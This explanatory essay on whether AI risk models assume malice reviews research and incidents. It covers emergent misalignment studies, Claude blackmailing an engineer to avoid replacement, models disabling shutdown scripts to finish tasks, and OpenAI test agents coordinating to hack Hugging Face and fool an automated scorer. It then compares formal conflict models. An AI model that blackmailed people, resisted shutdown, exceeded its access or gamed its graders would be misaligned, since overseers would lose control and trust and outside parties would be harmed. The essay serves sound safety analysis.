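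Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous advice, so fine-tuning on such advice would make the model more likely to imitate a villain. The model would then also adopt the villain's other attitudes, including ones that the fine-tuning examples never mention.

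Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each, had the same effect. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers. It became misaligned although it had no malicious text to copy, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not cause misalignment.

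The change was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models they studied. By strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, they got misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models they tested. Most of the features that produced misaligned answers involved the pursuit of power and control.

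The researchers searched a million web documents for the passages that most activated these features, to trace where the features came from. Stories about villains and domination recurred among those passages. Fine-tuning a model on these human-written documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model had turned it into questions and answers. Training a model to answer as a villain apparently affects it more than training it on text about villains.

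### Training text about hostile AI

The internet also contains many stories and forecasts in which the villain is an AI. Some researchers worry that this text could be self-fulfilling, because a model that has learned how AIs usually behave in stories may behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

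The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable and one misaligned action. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't describe. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions that match the added documents | Other questions |
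|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that spread to other questions, unlike the small effect of hostile text. After all the models went through the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely, the model trained on more text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. The benefit of the good examples lasted through the further training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary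 text.

The effect of filtering is harder to interpret. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the improvement may not be due to removing the stories. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition because of the expense. The misaligned options were actions such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, which would serve an AI indifferent to humans, so the study shows little about spite.

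Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude models had resorted to blackmail in a test where they faced shutdown. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools, so the models fell back on what they had learned earlier about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company blaming internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

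Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that fiction caused the blackmail, because the researchers added good stories and did not compare models trained with and without the bad ones.

Other researchers are less worried. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, who has written about the possibility, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, states its view in the title *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

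An experiment on a different motive suggests that later training can easily outweigh such text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of rules, even when another ship would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the right ship under the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with decisions that put profit first reduced this to 13%.

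A few examples of the opposite conduct might override good stories as easily as hostile ones. The model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A model's stated motives, whether kind or cruel, can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

### A character or a motive

On one reading, the models in these experiments are playing a character. The toxic persona comes from villains in the training text and sounds like a caricature. The same model may answer a question kindly once and murderously the next time. In the tests of Claude, misalignment was much more common when the AI in the scenario had another name. In *Conditional misalignment*, models with a Hitler persona called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. With different instructions, the rate of misaligned answers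 ranged from 3% to 19%. An agent with a settled wish to harm people would presumably be more consistent, and it would be surprising if 35 steps of training on secure code were enough to remove that wish.

On the other reading, it matters little whether the villain is only a character the system is playing. If the system controlled a power station, it could endanger people as much by playing that role for an hour as by hating them all its life. Harmful conduct can also appear without villainous talk. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they scored zero on the main test of misalignment. The toxic persona feature was still more active in one such model.

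The first reading seems better supported as an account of motive. None of these experiments shows a model with a stable goal of harming people, and most of them measured answers to questions, not actions. But the second reading is right that hostility doesn't have to be designed. Betley's team wanted to study insecure code and were surprised when the model expressed a wish to enslave humans.

The results also raise a difficulty for the formal models, which treat w as a fixed number. If an AI's attitude to people depends on which character it is playing, w could be positive in one conversation and negative in the next. A few thousand bad examples or an unusual instruction might then make the AI hostile, even if the threat of shutdown and the chance of victory stayed the same.

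Researchers could test for real spite by giving a model a task and letting it harm someone only by sacrificing some of its performance on that task. They could then increase the sacrifice until the model stopped. An indifferent model would stop as soon as the harm required any sacrifice. The sacrifice at which a spiteful model stopped would give an estimate of w. Baines and colleagues did something similar with their dispatcher when they increased what it had to give up to follow the charter. The model that had seen only ambiguous examples kept following the charter as the sacrifice grew, while the one that had seen a few profit-seeking examples abandoned it much sooner.

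## What AI systems have done when people stood in their way

Most of the experiments on spite measured models' written answers to questions. Researchers have also observed what AI systems do when a person, an order or a faulty task keeps them from a goal.

### A threat of replacement and a conflict of goals

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI working on its own inside a fictional company chooses to harm the company or its staff. The study grew out of an earlier test, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

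Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from other companies. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep running. A *Literature Review* of the study lists blackmail, corporate espionage and "lethal inaction", which means leaving someone to die.

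The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the AI and whether its plans conflicted with the AI's goal. The table shows what reason each combination gives the AI to do harm.

| | The company keeps the AI | The company will replace the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict of goals** | None | To avoid replacement |
| **Conflict of goals** | To protect its goal | Both |

In Anthropic's study, either the threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could lead to harmful conduct. The formal models also separate these two triggers. The threat of replacement corresponds to the shutdown probability p in Saklakov's model, where an AI that nobody threatens never attacks. The conflict of goals corresponds to temptation in Salib and Goldstein's game, where an AI gains by attacking even people who would have left it alone.

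The top-right combination is the most informative. In one version, Anthropic gave each model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement had exactly the same goals and performed better. An AI that cared only about results would lose nothing by being replaced, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. We would expect this of Saklakov's AI, whose reward ends when it stops running, even if another system continues its work.

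The models' written reasoning suggests several motives. Some models didn't believe that the new system shared their goals. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake. A few asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. An AI that distrusts its successor may be protecting its goal, so the test doesn't fully isolate the wish to survive.

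None of these motives is spite. A blackmailer offers to spare the victim in return for something, which makes sense only if it wants that thing more than it wants the victim to suffer. An AI that mainly wanted to hurt the engineer could have revealed the affair at once.

The scenario is also contrived. The researchers gave the AI a reason to act and a secret it could use for blackmail, and few real inboxes contain both. The blackmail rate therefore measures how often a model resorts to blackmail in one story, and is a poor guide to how often an AI at work would do so. A model may also recognise the story as fiction and play the part the plot suggests. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate, because all the conditions share the same artificial setting. Developers can change the rates through training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with Claude.

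Some later results don't fit either trigger. In April, Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other AI models, although an AI in Saklakov's model would gain nothing by saving another. The researchers suggested that the AI models might be copying the way people protect one another, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

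### Models that avoided shutdown to finish a task

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. As Thorstad explains, the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled or avoided a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Resistance varied greatly between models and also depended on how the instructions were worded. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's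 message. Thorstad points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. They used a stricter measure than Palisade did, so a model that looked around before accepting shutdown counted as disobeying. They ran 1,000 trials for each condition.

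| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| To allow shutdown if a message came | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown mattered more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

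The clearer instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders and that it was unclear to them which took priority. Among the trials where Gemini resisted, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of those without advance warning and 89% of those where the researchers had told it to allow shutdown. One researcher compared its position to that of a player in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game early, and who might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

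Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. In one version, allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", but some of OpenAI's models still resisted. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. A member of the Palisade team replied that the two groups largely agreed about the motive. He said the behaviour came mostly from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed the models wanted survival for its own sake. But he thought nobody yet understood the models' motives well enough to be satisfied.

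A simple inequality shows what the experiments can reveal about motive. Let T be the value the AI places on finishing its task, S the value it places on staying switched on for its own sake, and O the weight it gives to the order to allow shutdown. The AI resists if

T + S > O

Once the task was finished, T was zero and the models complied every time, so S must have been smaller than O. When the researchers put the order above the task, O exceeded T and S together. These results limit how large S can be but don't show that it is zero.

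On one reading, the model was trying to do what the user asked but misjudged which request mattered more, so its resistance was an accident. On the other, it resisted because it inferred that it could not finish the task if it was switched off. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and it requires no desire to live. Both readings predict that the model will resist during a task, comply afterward and give way to a clear enough order.

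The two readings would lead to different predictions if T came from training instead of from the user's request. A model that had only misunderstood would still give way once someone explained what they wanted, but one that had acquired a strong goal of its own in training might not.

People who accept the same results also disagree about how reassuring they are. If developers can state limits in plain language and AIs obey them, controlling an AI looks much easier. But an instruction to accept shutdown covers only one way an AI might get past people to reach its goal. Developers would have to foresee the others or find a general instruction that covered them all.

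### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI can use a known flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data as proof that it got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About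 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody had deliberately stood in the agents' way, but many of the agents had a task they could not complete. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the specified flaw is useless in 30–40% of the programs. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

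Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they believed the scoring system would check the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified flaw, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some hoped to find clues in records of earlier tests stored at Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

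| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the investigators, about 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online. The investigators' account fits the circumstances better, since many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and so that there was no solution to steal. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

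The attack was also unnecessary. Seven hundred agents attacked another company because they had a false belief about how OpenAI would grade them. OpenAI did not check how the agents had obtained their flags, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

### Serious harm without evident ill will

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that Hugging Face used to process datasets, according to OpenAI. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of the company's computing system. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, a judgement about the company rather than its agents.

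A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In the transcripts, many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some considered whether the attack was ethical. One explained why it carried on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." The transcripts contradict Fortune's own claim that the AI did not know it was hacking.

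A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen login details. A third vetoed another agent's proposed email asking a researcher for access to a dataset, because it considered the message manipulation. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried.

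This pattern fits indifference to people, or a weight on human welfare so small that it ruled out only the worst harm. It would also fit agents that had learned rules of good conduct but applied them inconsistently. It does not look like spite, because a spiteful agent would have welcomed the chance to delete the machines, even at some disadvantage to itself.

The intrusion was a mild form of instrumental hostility rather than a side effect, because the agents planned their way around Hugging Face's defences to get something the company had. They had no plan to weaken the company or anyone who worked there. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, and most of the agents' attempts to deceive were aimed at the automated scorer.

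Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, even when this could no longer help their own score, so the agents were not fighting to survive either. One agent with a very large remaining budget weighed the loss and chose to make the sacrifice. The AI in Saklakov's model, which values only its own future reward, would never do this. The agents behaved more like Salib and Goldstein's single player made up of many copies, although they sometimes quarrelled and worked at cross purposes.

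Clear instructions to use only the specified flaw didn't prevent the attack. The agents treated this rule as something to get around. Gemini, by contrast, complied in the shutdown test once its instructions made clear which order took priority. OpenAI later found that the standing instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during the test, though it described some of these experiments as preliminary.

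The motive probably came partly from training. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to set the time on a social media post through a website that had no such function. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This behavior became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked on a problem, the more likely they were to join the message board. A goal of passing the test and a habit of not giving up were enough to produce this conduct, without the villainous talk seen in emergent misalignment.

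The evidence about motive is limited. The investigators had six days and transcripts too long for people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, so its account may be too charitable. But the transcripts include the agents' private reasoning, which is better evidence than what a model says about itself when asked, because the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it.

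### From today's systems to a superintelligence

These cases show that an AI can seriously harm people it has nothing against, and that it doesn't need superhuman abilities to do it. It is much harder to infer how often a superintelligence would act this way, or how far it would go. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Thorstad separates three claims about resistance to shutdown: some current systems resist in some situations, some future systems probably will too, and some future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He questions whether the evidence for the first claim is strong enough to support the third. The evidence from the Hugging Face case is limited in the same way. An agent that steals data to improve its score might still refuse to kill people to do so, and the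 investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse under other circumstances.

Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of safety. If a model complies in all of 1,000 trials, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, 60 of 20,000 agents would resist. At OpenAI, a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 agents came to use, so rare behaviour can spread if agents can communicate. A more capable AI would also be better at recognising tests, and could behave well because it knew it was being tested.

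Greater ability could lead to less harm or more. A better-informed agent might have realised that nobody was checking how it got its flag, submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone. It would still have cheated, but with less harm and less chance of being noticed. If the task had actually required something from Hugging Face, though, a more capable agent with the same motive would have found it easier to steal.

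## Do these models assume malice? The models compared

The four families of hostility model and the two accounts of motive together give six explanations of why an AI might harm people. The table below lists the motive each one assumes and what starts the conflict.

| Model | Weight on human welfare (w) | Source of conflict | Trigger of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown decision (Saklakov) | 0 | Humans may switch the AI off | Seizing control becomes worth more than cooperating |
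| Attack or ignore (Salib and Goldstein) | 0 | Both sides want the same resources, and each fears the other | None, because attack is the better move from the start |
| Bargaining (Goldstein) | 0 | Both sides want a larger share | No deal exists that both would accept and keep |
| Populations (Lo and Zhao) | Does not appear | Some AIs put everything into copying themselves | The harm from a growing number of AIs outweighs normal human growth |
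| Indifferent AI (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) | 0 | The AI can use what people need | The resources become worth more than it costs to take them |
| Spiteful AI | Below 0 | The AI wants people to be worse off | The harm is worth more to the AI than what it loses by attacking |

The next table gives the parameter that removes the hostility, and what happens if humans stop threatening the AI or if it becomes far stronger than them.

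| Model | What removes the hostility | If humans stop threatening the AI | If the AI becomes far stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown decision | A low shutdown probability (p) or a high cost of takeover (C) | It leaves people alone, unless a takeover would bring it more resources | It attacks over a smaller risk of shutdown |
| Attack or ignore | A high value of future trade (V) | It still gains by attacking, unless trade is worth more | Trade no longer protects people |
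| Bargaining | Agreement about the AI's chance of victory (q), and slow change in it | It can demand almost everything | Peace leaves people with almost nothing |
| Populations | An aligned share above the required level (f_req) | Helping people no longer pays, and alignment disappears | It can restore itself, and alignment disappears |
| Indifferent AI | A high cost of taking (c), useful humans (v), or w above (R − c)/L | It can take the resources more cheaply | It takes them, perhaps with no plan concerning people |
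| Spiteful AI | A change in w itself | It attacks anyway | It attacks at less cost to itself, and may keep people alive to suffer |

In the worked case of the shutdown model, a government could bring peace by promising never to switch off its AI or use force against it, provided the AI believed the promise. The AI gains 47.75r by attacking when the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, but loses 2r by attacking when there is no risk.

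In the population model, the same promise could be disastrous. Selection favours helpful AIs there only because people choose which AIs to restart after shocks such as coordinated shutdowns. Without shocks, the aligned share in the earlier example falls from 9% to zero. In the bargaining model, people keep part of the resource only because they could fight for it. An AI with an even chance of winning settles for 0.4 of the resource if war would reduce its gain by 0.1. If people will never resist, its chance of winning is 1, and it can hold out for 0.9.

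A government would therefore need to know which model fits its AI before making such a promise, and the AI's behaviour might not reveal this. An AI could be peaceful today because nobody has threatened it yet, because it is waiting for better odds, or because it has no use yet for human land.

The AI's motives stay the same in every model. Where peace gives way to conflict, the cause is a change in costs, odds or numbers. A more powerful AI also leaves people worse off in every model, although Salib and Goldstein think larger gains from trade could offset this for a while.

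### Indifference instead of hatred

The idea that a machine could be dangerous without ill will is older than any of these models. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people could not interfere with a machine once it was running, they had better be sure its purpose was the one they wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in 2003, in a passage Eden quotes. Well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom describes the mistake as a failure to give the machine the goal of philanthropy, which in the notation used here means that the programmers left w at zero.

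Yudkowsky (2008) gave the idea its most famous wording in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. He later restated the point in economic terms in a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate anyone, but leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost. In the model of an AI that takes what people need, this cost is R − c, the value of the resources minus the cost of taking them. Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice".

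Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a reason to expect such goals. He argues that an AI that wants only to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of π would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Its behavior changes because it has gained the power to pursue the goal it always had, not because it has come to hate anyone.

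In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the Hollywood idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". His example is a simpler machine, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

Yudkowsky's sentence describes competition for resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem is its formal counterpart. Russell's robot defends itself against shutdown, as Saklakov's AI does. Russell rejects the idea of evil machines, but he still describes humans and AI as opponents in a game when he compares the result to a global chess match against determined machines.

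By 2016 the idea had become a standard correction to popular accounts. Eden's report on the singularity debate lists it among its conclusions and says that critics often attack the plots of films such as *Terminator* instead of what researchers have written. It adds that a well-meaning AI could also be dangerous if it didn't understand what people value. For example, it might decide that a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs was best for humanity. Such an AI has a positive w but the wrong idea of H.

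Eden also argues that we can safely ignore the possibility that AIs will spontaneously develop human traits such as malevolence. This argument is much weaker now that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Experiments on emergent misalignment also produced models that talked like villains, though nobody had intended this. These models did not show a stable wish to harm people, but their behaviour makes it harder to dismiss malice without looking for it.

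### Why sceptics reach the opposite conclusion

Some sceptics also deny that an AI would have a human urge to dominate, but they conclude that there is little to fear. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as writing that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker considers it equally possible that AI will develop along what he calls female lines and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. A reader who commented on the column stated the underlying biological premise, that human desires come from evolution and hormones, not from intelligence. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such arguments, lists the related claim that someone would have to program in drives for self-preservation and control, because they do not just appear.

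A small addition to the notation shows where the two sides part. Let d be the value that an AI places on dominating people for its own sake. If an attack advances the AI's own goal by g and lowers human welfare by L, the AI gains from it when

g + d > wL

Pinker gives a reason to set d to zero. The AI then attacks whenever g > wL, so an AI with w = 0 still attacks whenever g is positive. A sceptic who concludes that people are safe must also assume either that the AI will care about them enough or that harming them will never help it. In the first comparison of motives, one attack meant a gain of 10 for the AI and a loss of 20 for humans, so w would have to be at least 0.5 to prevent it. Pinker's imagined AI has no desire to annihilate innocent people, which rules out a negative w but not a w of zero.

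Yudkowsky and Russell also set d to zero. They expect trouble because they think g will often be positive. The sign of g depends on what people own, what they can sell, whether they threaten to switch the AI off and how well they can defend themselves. The sceptics are right in some cases, for example when nobody threatens the AI in the shutdown model and a takeover would bring it no new resources. Then g is negative, and an indifferent AI leaves people alone.

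Russell uses his coffee robot to answer the claim that an AI would protect itself only if someone programmed it to. The robot is told only to fetch coffee, but it has a reason to stay switched on because it can't do that when it is off. The shutdown experiments partly support him. Gemini often avoided shutdown in the middle of a task, but it complied once researchers made clear that shutting down took priority over the task.

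Even if an AI could get a drive for control only from a programmer, someone might program it in. Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against scepticism, because it seems that nothing could stop a person who set out to build one. Eden dismisses only malice that arises spontaneously, so the argument that AI would be indifferent to humans doesn't cover this danger either.

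### Testing the charge of malice

The objection fails if it means that these models assume malice. Four of the six set w, how much the AI cares about people, to zero. The population model has no w, and only the account of the spiteful AI makes it negative. Salib and Goldstein's game leads to war even when the AI cares slightly about people, and humans start the war in the bargaining example with a growing AI.

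Another test is to make the AI spiteful and see whether the results change. The table compares an indifferent AI with a spiteful one (w = −0.5).

| Case | Indifferent AI (w = 0) | Spiteful AI (w = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown model with no threat (p = 0, C = r) | Never attacks | Attacks if people would lose more than 4r |
| Trade worth 6000 to each side, with humans certain to trade | Trades | Attacks |
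| Bargaining with war costs of 0.1 and 0.3 | Acceptable deals span 0.4 of the resource | Acceptable deals span 0.27 of the resource |

The middle column shows the modellers' own results, which do not assume malice. The right-hand column shows the results if malice were added to their equations, which would make peace harder to keep.

### Where the objection has force

The objection is more persuasive when applied to the actions the models allow. In the basic shutdown and attack-or-ignore models, an AI has only one harmful action, and it targets an opponent, which leaves little room for side effects.

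Suppose the AI that cooperates because it would have to give up 50r to seize control has another option. It could stay under human control and raise its reward by 10% by cooling its computers with a river that farmers need. Cooperation is worth 50.25r to this AI and confrontation 49r, but draining the river is worth 55.3r. Saklakov's criterion would class the AI as at peace with humans even though draining the river killed the farmers' crops.

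People could still prevent this. If draining the river raised its risk of shutdown from 1% to slightly more than 1.2% per step, the AI would do better to leave the river alone. But people would first have to notice the damage, trace it to the AI and make the higher risk credible.

Salib and Goldstein define an attack broadly enough to include the river's pollution, since their definition covers anything that could stop people from pursuing their goals. But their payoffs are those of a fight, and they rest on assumptions that make sense for armies but have little to do with pollution.

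A gradual loss of influence is even harder to represent. People might hand over one decision after another because an AI makes each one better, until they could no longer take any back. Since nobody attacks at any step, the result would count as peace in both Saklakov's model and the bargaining model.

The game and the bargaining model also assume rough parity of power, so neither covers an AI far more powerful than people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem does not make this assumption. Writers who warn about indifference and writers who study war may therefore be describing the same AI at different stages of its growth. Salib and Goldstein chose the earlier stage because the law can still influence an AI then, but their advice may be useless later.

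Words such as "hostile" and "fight" can also mislead readers. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that describing a planning system in terms of desire, fear or resentment is convenient, but warn that this can obscure the cause of its behaviour. Most readers would take an "attack" to mean a battle, when here it can mean a company retraining its software.

The choice of words could affect decisions. In the shutdown game with nine-to-one stakes, humans switch off the AI if they think it is more than 10% likely to fight. If talk of a hostile AI moved their estimate from 8% to 12%, they would switch off a system they would otherwise have kept.

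Some of the modellers anticipated that readers would take their models as claims about an AI's psychology. Salib and Goldstein write that their AIs don't need to hate anyone, and Lo and Zhao define alignment by what an AI does, whatever its motive. These statements answer the charge that the models assume malice, but readers may remember the labels better than the disclaimers. Renaming the two moves "take control" and "carry on" would not change any payoff or equilibrium.

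### A risk model without motives

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving motive out. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It begins with the disaster and works back to the events that would have to combine to cause it. Barrett and Baum trace the catastrophe to six conditions:

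- An AI that improves itself could become superintelligent.
- People build a "seed" AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails, and the AI becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

This kind of catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Its probability is the product of the six conditions' probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier conditions hold. Other parts of the tree list alternatives, any one of which is enough. If the alternatives are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 minus the product of their probabilities of not occurring.

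Barrett and Baum did not know whether some of the safety measures would each be enough alone or would all have to succeed. For example, developers could build safe goals into an AI before it starts to improve itself, or correct its goals during the process. If each method has an independent 30% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% when either method is enough, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% when both are needed. Barrett and Baum marked such points "AND/OR?" in the diagram.

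The 2016 model contains no numbers. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some by comparing Bostrom's arguments with those of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Baum and his colleagues treated three conditions as certain: that superintelligence is possible, that people build a seed AI and that nothing deters it. For the other three, they estimated what each man's arguments imply, then combined the two estimates, weighting each by how plausible they found the arguments.

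| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| **Catastrophe (product)** | **0.51** | **0.10** | **0.25** |

The two men differ over containment because they disagree about the treacherous turn. Goertzel doubts that an AI less intelligent than people could keep up an elaborate deception, so he expects it to reveal its bad values while people can still correct it. Baum and colleagues gave his view a weight of 90%, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people. That reason is weaker now that agents at OpenAI have tried to deceive an automated scorer. But weighting the two views equally would raise the estimated probability of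 catastrophe only from 25% to 27%, because both men's arguments imply similar chances that containment fails.

Baum and colleagues have little confidence in these numbers. They think 25% is probably too high, partly because they treated the creation of a seed AI as certain. They also made the other estimates with little effort, and if even one of them should be very low, the total could be too high by several orders of magnitude. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues more generally that experts who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe are often making their best guess, since there is little evidence to go on. He recommends that analysts also use methods for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

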